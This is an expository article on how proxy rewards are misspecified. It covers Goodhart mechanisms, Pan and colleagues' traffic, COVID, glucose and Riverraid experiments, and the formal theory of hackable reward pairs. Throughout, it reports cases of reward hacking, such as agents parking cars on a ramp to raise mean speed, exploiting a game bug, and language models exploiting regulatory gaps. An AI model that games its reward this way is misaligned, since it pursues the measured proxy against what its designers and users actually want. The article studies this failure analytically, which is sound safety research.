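# Wrong weights, wrong features, wrong scope: how proxy rewards are misspecified and whether the error predicts the failure

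## Proxy rewards and the four ways they come apart from the goal

A proxy reward is the score that developers train an AI system to maximise when they have no usable score for what they actually want. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number from a reward function after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The true reward would score outcomes as the designers want, but they rarely have it. The usual reason, according to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), is that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so the system optimises an approximation. Another reason, given in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), is that designers write a reward with certain training situations in mind and make sure it leads to good behaviour there,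 but the system later meets situations that nobody had considered.

A video platform wants satisfied viewers, but satisfaction is harder to measure than watch time. In 2012, YouTube explained in *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* that it would stop basing its suggestions on views, because views favoured videos that people clicked on and then abandoned. It would instead promote videos that lengthen viewing, reasoning that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. In September 2021, YouTube qualified this in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, writing that "not all watchtime is equal" and giving the example of someone who stays up late watching random videos. It had started asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counted watch time as valuable only when the rating was four or five.

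Surveys come closer to the goal, but they yield few answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the short-video company Kuaishou attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of video views and that viewers respond to fewer than 2% of these. That is fewer than one answer per 10,000 views, whereas every view produces a watch time.

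### States, policies and values

Researchers usually describe such a system as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice. The *state* is the information the system has when it chooses. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023), it consists of the user's profile and past behaviour, the context of the request and the candidate videos. The *action* is what the system does next; in *Learned Ranking Function* (2024), it is an ordering of the candidates. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, the system receives a reward $R(s,a)$, in our case the number of minutes watched.

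A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. The sum of the discounted rewards over one run is the *return*. A policy's *value*, $J(\pi)$, is its expected return.

There is a second way to write the value, and most of the theory of proxy rewards rests on it. The *visit count* $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. As Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set it out, the value is then

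$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a) = \langle R, F^\pi \rangle .$$

This is an inner product, the sum of each reward multiplied by its matching visit count. The visit counts depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so we can hold a policy fixed and score it under two reward functions.

Rewards often have a structure of their own. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a reward as a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable quantities:

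$$R(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a) = \theta_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_k\phi_k(s,a).$$

For the recommender, let $\phi_1$ be the minutes watched after a recommendation and $\phi_2$ the number of stars the viewer would give if asked. The weights $\theta$ set how much each feature counts. A system rewarded only for watch time has $\theta = (1, 0)$, while designers who care only about satisfaction would want $\theta^* = (0, 1)$. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its expected discounted feature totals, so the totals for minutes and stars are enough to calculate it. Choosing the weights is harder. Abbeel and Ng use the example of highway driving, with features such as collisions and lane position, and admit that although they drive competently, they could not confidently write down the reward for driving well.

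As a toy example, suppose the viewer is in the same state at every request and the system can recommend either a tutorial (6 minutes, 4 stars) or a string of clips (10 minutes, 1 star). With $\gamma = 0.9$, the visit counts add up to 10.

| Policy | Visit counts (tutorial, clips) | Proxy value (minutes) | True value (stars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the tutorial | 10, 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Each half the time | 5, 5 | 80 | 25 |
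| Always the clips | 0, 10 | 100 | 10 |

### Reward hacking

Each step down the table raises the proxy value and lowers the true value, which is informally called *reward hacking*. Skalse and colleagues also define hackability, a formal relation between two reward functions that holds when at least one change of policy has this effect. They use "optimising" to mean any search that tends to move towards policies with more proxy reward, and such a search can lower the true reward long before it reaches an optimum. In the pattern they illustrate, proxy and true reward rise together at first, then the true reward drops while the proxy keeps rising.

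Real platforms seldom show a reversal as clear as the one in the table. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking picked for each of 806 users and the ten latest tweets from accounts those users followed. They asked the users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking increased time on the platform. Users rated its tweets slightly higher overall (0.06 standard deviations) but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. If stated preference is the true reward, only the political part of the timeline looks like reward hacking.

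Li and colleagues fed questionnaire answers into Kuaishou's ranking model and ran a seven-day test in two settings of the app. Watch time rose by about half a per cent, and the satisfaction measure also rose, by 0.9% in one setting and 0.5% in the other. But they had included satisfaction in the training signal, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when a system optimizes for watch time alone.

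The problem also occurs outside recommender systems. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes language models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit gaps in regulations. They did this because it earned more reward, although nobody had told them to look for gaps.

### Four Goodhart mechanisms

The term "reward hacking" refers to an outcome, whatever its cause. The standard account of the causes builds on Goodhart's law, economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms for this breakdown in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their setup, a regulator (whoever uses the measure) cares about a goal $G$ but can act only on a metric $M$. In the simplest case, the regulator sets a threshold and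 admits only states of the world in which $M$ exceeds it.

*Regressional* Goodhart needs nothing more than an imperfect metric:

$$M = G + \text{noise}.$$

A state with a very high $M$ probably has both a high $G$ and positive noise. If goal and noise are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, the expected goal is half the metric, so a video that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height is correlated with ability, but the trend is weaker among the players selected than in general. In this simple model the expected goal still rises with the metric, so the regulator can expect less than the metric indicates but more than a random pick would give.

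Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), earlier formal work found that how much harm it does depends on whether the goal or the error has the thicker tail, meaning that it takes extreme values more often. If huge errors are much more common than huge merit, the highest scores are mostly errors, and beyond some point stricter selection brings the expected value of the goal back towards the average.

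In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the world into a region where the relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. One form is model insufficiency, where the metric rests on a simplified relationship that was accurate enough over the observed range. In this case $M = G + G'$, where the error $G'$ was small in that range. Suppose satisfaction after $h$ hours of viewing a day is $h - 0.1h^2$. Among people who watch for less than an hour, the rule "satisfaction equals hours" is off by less than 0.1. At eight hours the rule predicts 8, but actual satisfaction is 1.6, the same as at two hours.

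The other form is a change of regime. The observed relationship may be perfectly correct as far as it goes, with a different one in force beyond some point $a$:

$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a. \end{cases}$$

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the extremal mechanism with a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit. Measured speed is a good guide to damage only below that limit, because above it the same reading can go with much worse damage. Fitting a better curve to data from below the limit would not reveal this. Demski and Garrabrant find this mechanism especially worrying because there may be no sign of trouble under weak optimisation.

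*Causal* Goodhart arises when the regulator acts on the world in a way that changes the metric but not the goal. Satisfied viewers let the next video play, which adds to the minutes watched, but autoplay runs the next video whether or not the viewer is satisfied. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator fixes the value of a variable $X$ on the path from goal to metric, which makes the two independent. They also describe cases where the regulator acts on a shared cause, as when a teacher drills general test-taking skill and two tests then agree less than they used to, or sets the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades.

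Learned rewards can fail in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model trained on human judgements may then learn to reward length, and optimising against it produces longer answers of the same quality. In that paper's experiments, causal Goodhart would have looked much like regressional Goodhart, so it is risky to infer the mechanism from a performance curve.

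*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goal. In the simplest model, the regulator attaches an incentive to the metric, so the agent's new goal is its old goal plus $M$. The agent then looks for a cause of $M$ that the regulator overlooked. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and local people bred cobras to collect the money. On YouTube, the overlooked cause was video length. The company's 2012 post mentions creators who shortened their videos to increase the share that viewers finished, and others who lengthened them to gain watch time. YouTube warned both groups that these tactics might well fail.

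The other agent can be a person or an AI system. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a large enough space of possible systems is bound to include some that behave adversarially. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the models in its experiments as too weak to behave this way, and cautions that its results might not carry over to stronger models.

### Selecting states and intervening on them

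The regressional and extremal mechanisms can arise from *selection* alone, where the regulator picks among states by their score without changing the process that produced the scores. The causal mechanism requires an *intervention*, which changes the process that linked the metric to the goal. An adversary can use either. A school that admits the applicants with the best test scores is selecting, and it gets able pupils, though slightly less able than their scores suggest. If a teacher instead rewrites the scores, which is an intervention, the average may be just as high, but the pupils learn nothing extra.

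The distinction matters because the same mistake can lead to failure through different mechanisms. Suppose a regulator believes that the goal drives the metric when some third factor drives both. Manheim and Garrabrant show that if the regulator only selects, the result is a worse regressional effect or an extremal one; a causal failure requires the regulator to intervene. Reinforcement learning involves both selection and intervention, because training selects among policies by their proxy value and every policy it tries also acts on the world. A recommender, for example, changes what its viewers do next.

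Demski and Garrabrant add that the mechanisms tend to appear in order as optimisation grows stronger: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They also suggest different remedies, so it would help a designer to know in advance which mechanism to expect. They propose estimating the goal in a way that allows for the noise to counter regressional Goodhart. For extremal Goodhart, they propose choosing at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of options instead of taking the highest scorer. Avoiding causal Goodhart requires a correct account of what would happen under each action.

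A designer can examine the proxy before training begins and check whether it gives the right features the wrong weights, uses the wrong features, or measures the right thing over too few states. The mechanism of failure also depends on what optimisation does with the proxy. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), the literature agrees that the gap between proxy and goal is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser's intent, and widens under optimisation pressure. If that is right, the kind of error should help predict the kind of failure, but this leaves open whether it is enough to predict the mechanism.

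## The three error types and the experiment that introduced them

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained AI systems on nine faulty proxy rewards, mainly to find out whether a faulty proxy does more damage as the system optimising it becomes more capable. They built the proxies by hand, in simulations where they could also write down a true reward and score the results with it. They labelled the errors misweighting, ontological error and scope error "to help interpret these proxies", and described each in only a few sentences. They did not argue that the three types cover every faulty reward, or that each type fails in its own way.

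### Definitions from road traffic

In a *misweighting*, the proxy and the true reward contain the same desiderata (the things the designers want) but disagree about their relative importance. Suppose the true reward penalises commute time and also acceleration, which stands for carbon emissions:

$$R = -(\text{commute time}) - \lambda\,(\text{acceleration}).$$

A proxy with the same two terms and a smaller $\lambda$ penalises emissions too little.

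An *ontological* error uses different desiderata to capture the same concept. A planner who wants less congestion could measure it by average commute time or by average speed, and a system may be able to improve one while the other gets worse.

In a *scope* error, the proxy reward measures what the designer wants, but only over a restricted domain, such as part of the road network or part of the day. If monitoring speeds on every road costs too much, a city might monitor only its highways. A system that optimises highway speed can push the congestion onto local streets.

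Misweighting is thus an error in a reward's weights, and an ontological error is one in its features.

### Four simulations

The traffic simulator contains mostly human-like cars, which drive as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The policy controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars. For each one, it observes the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. Pan and colleagues used two road layouts. In one, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a highway, and in the other, a highway narrows from four lanes to two and then to one.

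In the COVID simulator, social-distancing rules have five stages, and the policy decides each day whether to raise, lower or keep the current stage. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. The simulated population is based on data from Austin, Texas. In the glucose simulator, the policy chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes, based on the previous four hours of doses and noisy glucose readings. The fourth environment is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies. The policy sees only the pixels on the screen.

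They trained the policies with standard reinforcement learning algorithms, using PPO for traffic and COVID, SAC for glucose and IMPALA for Riverraid. They trained each policy on the proxy reward alone and used the true reward only for evaluation.

They define optimisation power as the effective search space of policies available to the agent, and they varied it in four ways. The main one was model size. They changed the width and depth of the neural networks, so that the number of parameters varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the environment. They did this for all nine proxies. The other three measures were robustness checks, each in a single environment:

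- In Riverraid, they trained the agent for more steps.
- In traffic, they made the actions finer. The simulator rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of some step size, and a smaller step allowed more precise driving.
- In COVID, they improved the observations by testing more of the population at random.

With finer actions in traffic, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More testing in COVID had a similar but weaker effect, lowering the true reward slightly. In these two checks, the more capable agents reached about the same proxy reward through behavior that was worse for the designers.

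### The nine proxies

The table lists the proxies and the verdicts Pan and colleagues reached. A phase transition is a threshold in model size at which the policy's behaviour changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply.

| Environment | Error type | Stated objective | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
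| Traffic | Misweighting | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Same | Speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Same | Monitors speed near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Misweighting | Balance economic, health and political costs | Penalises health cost too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ontological | Same | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
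| Riverraid | Misweighting | Score points while moving smoothly | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Same | Includes a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Minimise health risk | Risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Some of the sorting is debatable. The scope proxy measures speed, although the objective listed for traffic is commute time. If that objective also applies to this row, the only example of a scope error also contains the ontological error from the row above. The definition of an ontological error suggests that one measure replaces another, but the COVID proxy that leaves out political cost has no replacement for it, and could equally be described as giving it a weight of zero.

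Pan and colleagues worried more about the phase transitions than about the drops themselves. In four of the five failures, the behavior of larger models was hard to predict from that of small ones, so a developer who extrapolated from the trend would have missed the drop.

### Merging traffic, lockdowns and insulin

The clearest failure occurred on the road with the on-ramp, where the proxy rewarded a high average speed instead of a short average commute. Small models learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger models stopped the autonomous cars on the ramp so that they never merged. Cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so the average speed rose. The average commute became much longer because the cars on the ramp were stuck there.

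A made-up example shows how mean speed and mean commute can favour different outcomes. Suppose 18 cars are driving along a kilometre of highway and 2 are on the ramp. If the 2 cars merge, the highway traffic slows from 20 metres per second to 17 and the merging cars average 15. The mean speed is then 16.8 metres per second and the mean commute is about 60 seconds. If the ramp cars stop instead, the highway traffic stays at 20 and the mean speed is 18, even though the average includes the two stopped cars. After they have waited ten minutes, the mean commute has reached 105 seconds and is still rising. A stopped car keeps adding to the mean commute for as long as it waits, but it lowers the mean speed by only a limited amount because its own speed cannot fall below zero.

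In the COVID case, the proxy counted public health and the economy but not politics. The larger model tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one did, which kept both average intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, as the proxy rewarded. But the rules were strict when the public could see few signs of infection, and Pan and colleagues note that this may provoke unrest. The larger model is worse only if politics is counted, so someone who cared only about health and the economy would have preferred it.

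In the glucose case, the proxy was a medical measure of glycaemic risk, which Pan and colleagues describe as reflecting the likelihood of an acute episode of low blood sugar. They based the true reward on the point of view of a patient with little money, who may prefer the treatment with the lowest expected cost, including insulin at $0.32 a unit and emergency hospital visits at $1,350 each. Larger models lowered the risk further than smaller ones but used more insulin, and the total cost was higher.

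At those prices, cutting the chance of an emergency visit by one percentage point saves $13.50, which pays for about 42 units of insulin. The larger models must have used more extra insulin than that for each point of risk they removed. The true reward fell gradually, with no phase transition. The table lists the objective for this row as minimising health risk, which fits poorly with an account in which risk is the proxy and cost is the goal.

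In Riverraid, rewarding the wrong features did no harm as models grew. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, which they call a "pacifist run", and took the game score as the true reward. Larger models shot less, but they also flew better and survived longer. Because the game awards points for passing checkpoints, the proxy and true rewards rose together. However, some agents found a bug that holds the plane at the start of the level while the game continues, which earns a high pacifist reward without any progress.

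### Counting failures by type

Grouped by type, the true reward fell for one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the single scope error. It is tempting to conclude that wrong weights are safer than wrong features, but nine proxies are too few to support that. Suppose the type of error made no difference and the five failures fell at random among the nine proxies. The probability that the four misweighted proxies would contain at most one failure is

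$$\frac{\binom{4}{0}\binom{5}{5}+\binom{4}{1}\binom{5}{4}}{\binom{9}{5}} = \frac{1+20}{126} = \frac{21}{126} \approx 17\%.$$

So a split at least this favourable to misweighting would occur by chance about one time in six. If we leave out the scope error and compare only misweightings with ontological errors, the chance is 24%.

The nine proxies are not a random sample, either. The researchers chose how far to lower each weight, and a more severe misweighting might have failed where a mild one did not. The error types are also spread unevenly across the environments. Glucose, for example, has an ontological error but no misweighting to compare it with. Only three environments have both. On the merging road and in COVID, the proxy with the ontological error failed and the misweighted one did not, while in Riverraid neither failed.

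Two of the table's verdicts on misweighting are also less certain than they appear. One is for Riverraid, where the table lists no fall in true reward. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, true reward rose with the proxy at first, then fell as training continued. The table's verdicts appear to rest on the experiments that varied model size. A designer who planned to train one model for a long time would have concluded that this kind of misweighting does reduce true reward.

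The other concerns the merging road with too small a penalty on acceleration, which the table also marks as harmless. The evidence against this comes from a second part of the work, a benchmark called Polynomaly, which tests whether a detector can spot bad policies without seeing the true reward. Pan and colleagues trained policies of many sizes for it, and one of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous. In the benchmark, 7 of the 10 policies for this proxy were labelled problematic, compared with 7 of 23 for the speed proxy, the clearest failure in the study.

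These labels do not refute the table. The labeller judged each policy's true reward relative to that of the other policies, so "problematic" may mean only "worse than the others", and the benchmark leaves out ambiguous cases. The table records whether true reward falls as models grow, and a proxy can produce many poor policies without such a fall. A result of "no fall in true reward" therefore does not show that a proxy is safe to use.

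The comparison between types depends on how we count these two cases. If we count the Riverraid misweighting as a failure, two of the four misweightings failed, compared with four of the five other proxies. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to misweighting about 40% of the time. If we also count the merging road as a failure, three of the four misweightings failed, and the difference nearly disappears.

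The benchmark's results also weakly suggest that type might matter. Its simplest detectors compare a policy's actions with those of a policy that humans have checked, and average the difference over a run. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so 50% is chance. These detectors scored 81% and 89% on the two misweighted proxies but only between 45% and 60% on the two ontological ones. A detector that used the range of the differences instead of their average did better on the ontological proxies, at 71% and 88%. With only two proxies of each type, these differences could easily be due to the particular road and lockdown tasks.

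### Correlation between proxy and true reward

Pan and colleagues tested whether the failures occurred because the proxies had little connection to the goal. They calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a policy, first for a copy saved in the first 1% of training and then for the copy with the highest proxy reward. Most proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, including those where reward hacking occurred. The correlation was lower after training but still high. Only the speed proxy on the merging road had a negative correlation.

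The correlation between proxy and true rewards gave some warning of reward hacking. Highly correlated pairs showed none, and the worst cases occurred with negative correlation. A clearly positive but lower correlation did not rule out hacking.

The result also depends on whose behaviour supplies the data. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found a positive correlation between the same two measures, average speed and commute time. They measured it over single moments of driving, under a policy that imitates ordinary human drivers, whereas Pan and colleagues had used whole runs of policies in training. Among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, since hardly anyone stops on a ramp indefinitely. The correlation broke down once Laidlaw and colleagues had trained a policy on speed alone. Checking a proxy against existing behaviour therefore tests it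 under the conditions where it is most likely to look good.

### Later use of the environments

The counts by type still date from 2022. Researchers have since reused the environments many times, mostly to test ways of preventing or repairing reward hacking, for which they want proxies that fail. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, kept the traffic proxy based on speed, the COVID proxy that ignores political cost and a version of the glucose problem. They compared policies trained on each proxy with a base policy that imitates sensible behaviour, such as ordinary driving or a standard insulin controller. The figures below are median true rewards over five training runs, and closer to zero is better.

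| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

In all three environments, optimising the proxy gave a much worse result than not optimising at all. The failures are therefore real and large, but they aren't evidence of how often such proxies fail, because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training partly to ensure that reward hacking would occur.

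For their glucose problem, Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the true and proxy rewards that Pan and colleagues had used in 2022, making the patient's health risk the true reward and the monetary cost of insulin the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the same arrangement as Laidlaw and colleagues, but counts hospital visits as well as insulin in the cost.

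The failure also reverses. In 2022, the larger models gave more insulin than the cost-conscious patient would have wanted, while in the newer version the policy saves money by giving less, and the patient's glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. Most readers will find the newer version a more natural example of reward hacking, since few people would call it a failure when a treatment protects a patient at some extra expense. But both versions involve the same conflict between cost and health, and they differ only in whose goal counts as the true one.

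*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) treats that choice as open and gives the traffic, COVID and glucose tasks two alternative true rewards each. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) sets the choice aside and uses the 2022 reward functions for ordinary control tasks, to compare ways of finding a good policy.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) also adopts the three error types, with some loss of precision, and classes its traffic, COVID and glucose proxies as ontological. It lists the exact features and weights. In traffic, the proxy and the true reward have the same terms for acceleration and distance between cars, with the same weights, and differ only in that the proxy uses speed and the true reward uses commute time. The COVID proxy omits political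 cost, which has a weight of 10 in the true reward, the same as infections. The level of restrictions has a weight of only 0.1.

Liu and colleagues give two examples of scope errors that stretch the definition, under which a proxy applies the right measure to too few places or times. In the first, a robot waters tomatoes in a small grid world, and the proxy gives a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler. The designers never wanted to reward that, so the error is closer to a wrong feature. In the second, a small language model replaces a larger one and scores the same answers less reliably. None of their five environments has a misweighted proxy, so their experiments cannot show whether misweighting would again produce few failures, as it did in 2022.

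## When two different rewards do no harm to each other

Two reward functions can differ in every number without either being wrong. If the true reward counts dollars and the proxy counts cents, a system trained on the proxy behaves as its designers want. So before we sort a proxy's errors into types, we need to know which differences are errors. Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of hackability provides a test, because it depends only on how rewards rank policies.

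### Hackable pairs and simplifications

Take a fixed environment and a set of policies, and let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be a policy's value under the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$. The rewards form a *hackable pair* on that set if it contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*, meaning that the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. Two policies that tie under one reward may still get different values under the other.

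Some unhackable pairs are uninteresting. Two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank the policies in the set the same way, ties included. A reward is *trivial* if every policy in the set has the same value under it. A system cannot hack a trivial proxy, but it cannot learn anything from it either.

A *simplification* is a more useful case. $R_2$ is a simplification of $R_1$ if it turns at least one strict ranking into a tie, reverses none, and keeps all existing ties. A designer might hope to get a simplification by leaving detail out of a reward.

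Because unhackability is not transitive, a designer could revise a proxy several times, with each version unhackable relative to the one before, and still end up with a proxy that is hackable relative to the true reward.

### The cleaning robot

In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean all, some or none of three rooms, the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A reward gives each room a number, and the robot receives the sum for the rooms it cleans. We first consider only the eight deterministic policies, each of which always cleans the same rooms.

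Suppose the true reward for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is $[1,1,1]$, and the designers leave out the kitchen, so the proxy is $[1,1,0]$. A policy that scores higher than another on this proxy must clean at least one more of the two rewarded rooms. The lower-scoring policy can make up only one point by cleaning the kitchen, so it can at best tie on the true reward, and the two rewards are unhackable. If the designers also leave out the bedroom, the proxy is $[1,0,0]$. Cleaning only the attic then beats cleaning the bedroom and kitchen by 1 to 0 on the proxy but loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward.

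Wrong weights can be safe or unsafe too. Let the true reward be $[1,1.5,2]$ and the proxy $[1,1,1]$, which just counts rooms. The best single room is worth 2 and the worst pair is worth 2.5, so cleaning more rooms is always better. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two rooms, yet the proxy gives the pair a higher reward.

Only one of the two safe proxies is a simplification of its true reward. The room-counting proxy is a simplification of $[1,1.5,2]$, because the eight policies have eight different true values and the proxy only gives some of them the same value. The proxy $[1,1,0]$ is not a simplification of $[1,1,1]$, because it gives different values to cleaning the attic and cleaning the kitchen, which tie on the true reward.

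Skalse and colleagues suggest as an intuition that designers can omit details as long as these matter less, taken together, than any single detail they keep, but this isn't quite enough. Suppose the true reward is $[3,4,2]$ and the proxy is $[3,4,0]$. The kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms. Yet the proxy ranks cleaning the bedroom above cleaning the attic and kitchen, 4 to 3, while the true reward ranks it below, 4 to 5. The omission is safe only if the omitted rooms are together worth no more than the smallest non-zero gap between two policies' proxy values. That gap is 1 for both $[1,1,0]$ and $[3,4,0]$. The omitted kitchen is worth 1 in the first case, which meets the condition, and 2 in the second, which doesn't.

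### Randomised policies

The safe cases depend on these gaps, and a robot that can randomise can make the gaps as small as it likes. Take the proxy $[1,1,0]$ again, with the true reward $[1,1,1]$:

| Policy | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic, with probability 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clean the bedroom with probability 0.5 and the kitchen for certain | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The first policy now scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the pair is hackable. The room-counting proxy fails in the same way when the true reward is $[1,1.5,2]$. Cleaning the attic for certain scores 1 on the proxy, while cleaning the kitchen with probability 0.9 scores 0.9, but their true rewards are 1 and 1.8.

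Skalse and colleagues proved that two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they are equivalent. This holds in every environment with finitely many states and actions, as long as all states are reachable. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is linear in its visit counts.

1. Start from a policy that takes every action with positive probability in every state. Its visit counts can shift slightly in any direction that the environment allows, and some policy produces each of the shifted counts.
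2. The visit counts that have the same value as this policy under $R_1$ form a flat surface. Those with the same value under $R_2$ form another.
3. If the two surfaces differ, they cross and divide the neighbourhood into four wedges. In one wedge, value is higher under $R_1$ and lower under $R_2$. Some policy lies there, so the pair is hackable.
4. In an unhackable pair, the surfaces must therefore coincide. By linearity, they are then parallel everywhere, so $J_2 = aJ_1 + b$ for every policy. The number $a$ cannot be zero, because $R_2$ is not trivial, and it cannot be negative, because that would reverse the ranking. With a positive $a$, the two rankings are the same.

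One direction into the bad wedge is for the robot to clean the attic one percentage point more often and the kitchen five points less often. This raises the value under $[1,1,0]$ by 0.01 and lowers the true value by 0.04. It works from any policy that leaves room for both changes.

The theorem still applies if we consider only the kinds of policies a competent training process would produce, such as those whose value is within some small margin of the best, or those that are nearly deterministic. Each of these sets contains a policy together with all sufficiently small variations on it, and the proof requires nothing more.

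*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result with a more general proof that covers errors in both the reward and the environment model. The paper mainly studies systems that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment, where a policy's value is no longer linear in the part that is wrong. The proof compares how the two values respond to small changes in the policy. Either some change raises one value and lowers the other, which is a reversal, or no change does so anywhere and the two rankings are identical.

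### Finite sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues showed that for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, every reward does have a non-trivial partner that is unhackable but not equivalent. To find one, they gradually change the reward into its own negative, which reverses every ranking, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. Because the policies' values change continuously, the first ranking to change must pass through a tie, and the reward at that point is the partner.

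The original theorem requires only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that it also needs the visit counts not to all lie on one line. With only two policies, a second reward can rank them in the same order, rank them in the opposite order or tie them, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial, respectively. The correction makes little practical difference, because larger sets of policies usually meet the extra condition.

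Under that condition, a non-trivial simplification exists whenever no two policies in the set have the same true value. When some policies already tie, a simplification has to preserve those ties, so sometimes no non-trivial one exists. Designers also cannot freely choose which policies to tie. Skalse and colleagues found that in an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings, and any reward that ties three policies also ties the fourth.

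### Objections to the definition

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". A single reversal makes a pair of rewards hackable, however small the reversal is and however unlikely training is to find it. Hacking cannot occur with an unhackable pair, but it may not occur with a hackable pair either.

The main concern *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* raises about its definition is symmetry: a pair of rewards counts as hackable whichever one rises while the other falls. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would do very well on its designers' broader values and badly on a reward for clean dishes. That possible policy is enough to make the pair hackable, but a robot is unlikely to find it while learning to wash dishes. Simple policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward are more worrying. Training might find one early on, leading the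 designers to trust the proxy, and further training would then lower the true reward.

They suggest relaxing the definition either by counting only reversals in which the true values differ by more than some margin $\varepsilon$, or by weighting reversals by how likely they are to come up in training. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops the first idea for errors in a system's model of its environment, and requires the values to differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in both the model and the real environment.

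The same reasoning gives a bound for rewards. If two rewards never differ by more than $\eta$ in a single step, no policy's value differs by more than $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ between them. So if the two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, the gap between the policies' values is at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ under at least one of the rewards. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is 1, compared with a total value of 10 for a reward of 1 at every step.

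Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition of hacking that treats the proxy and the true reward differently, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use it in one of their proofs. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Hacking occurs when the proxy's optimal policy has a lower true value than the reference policy.

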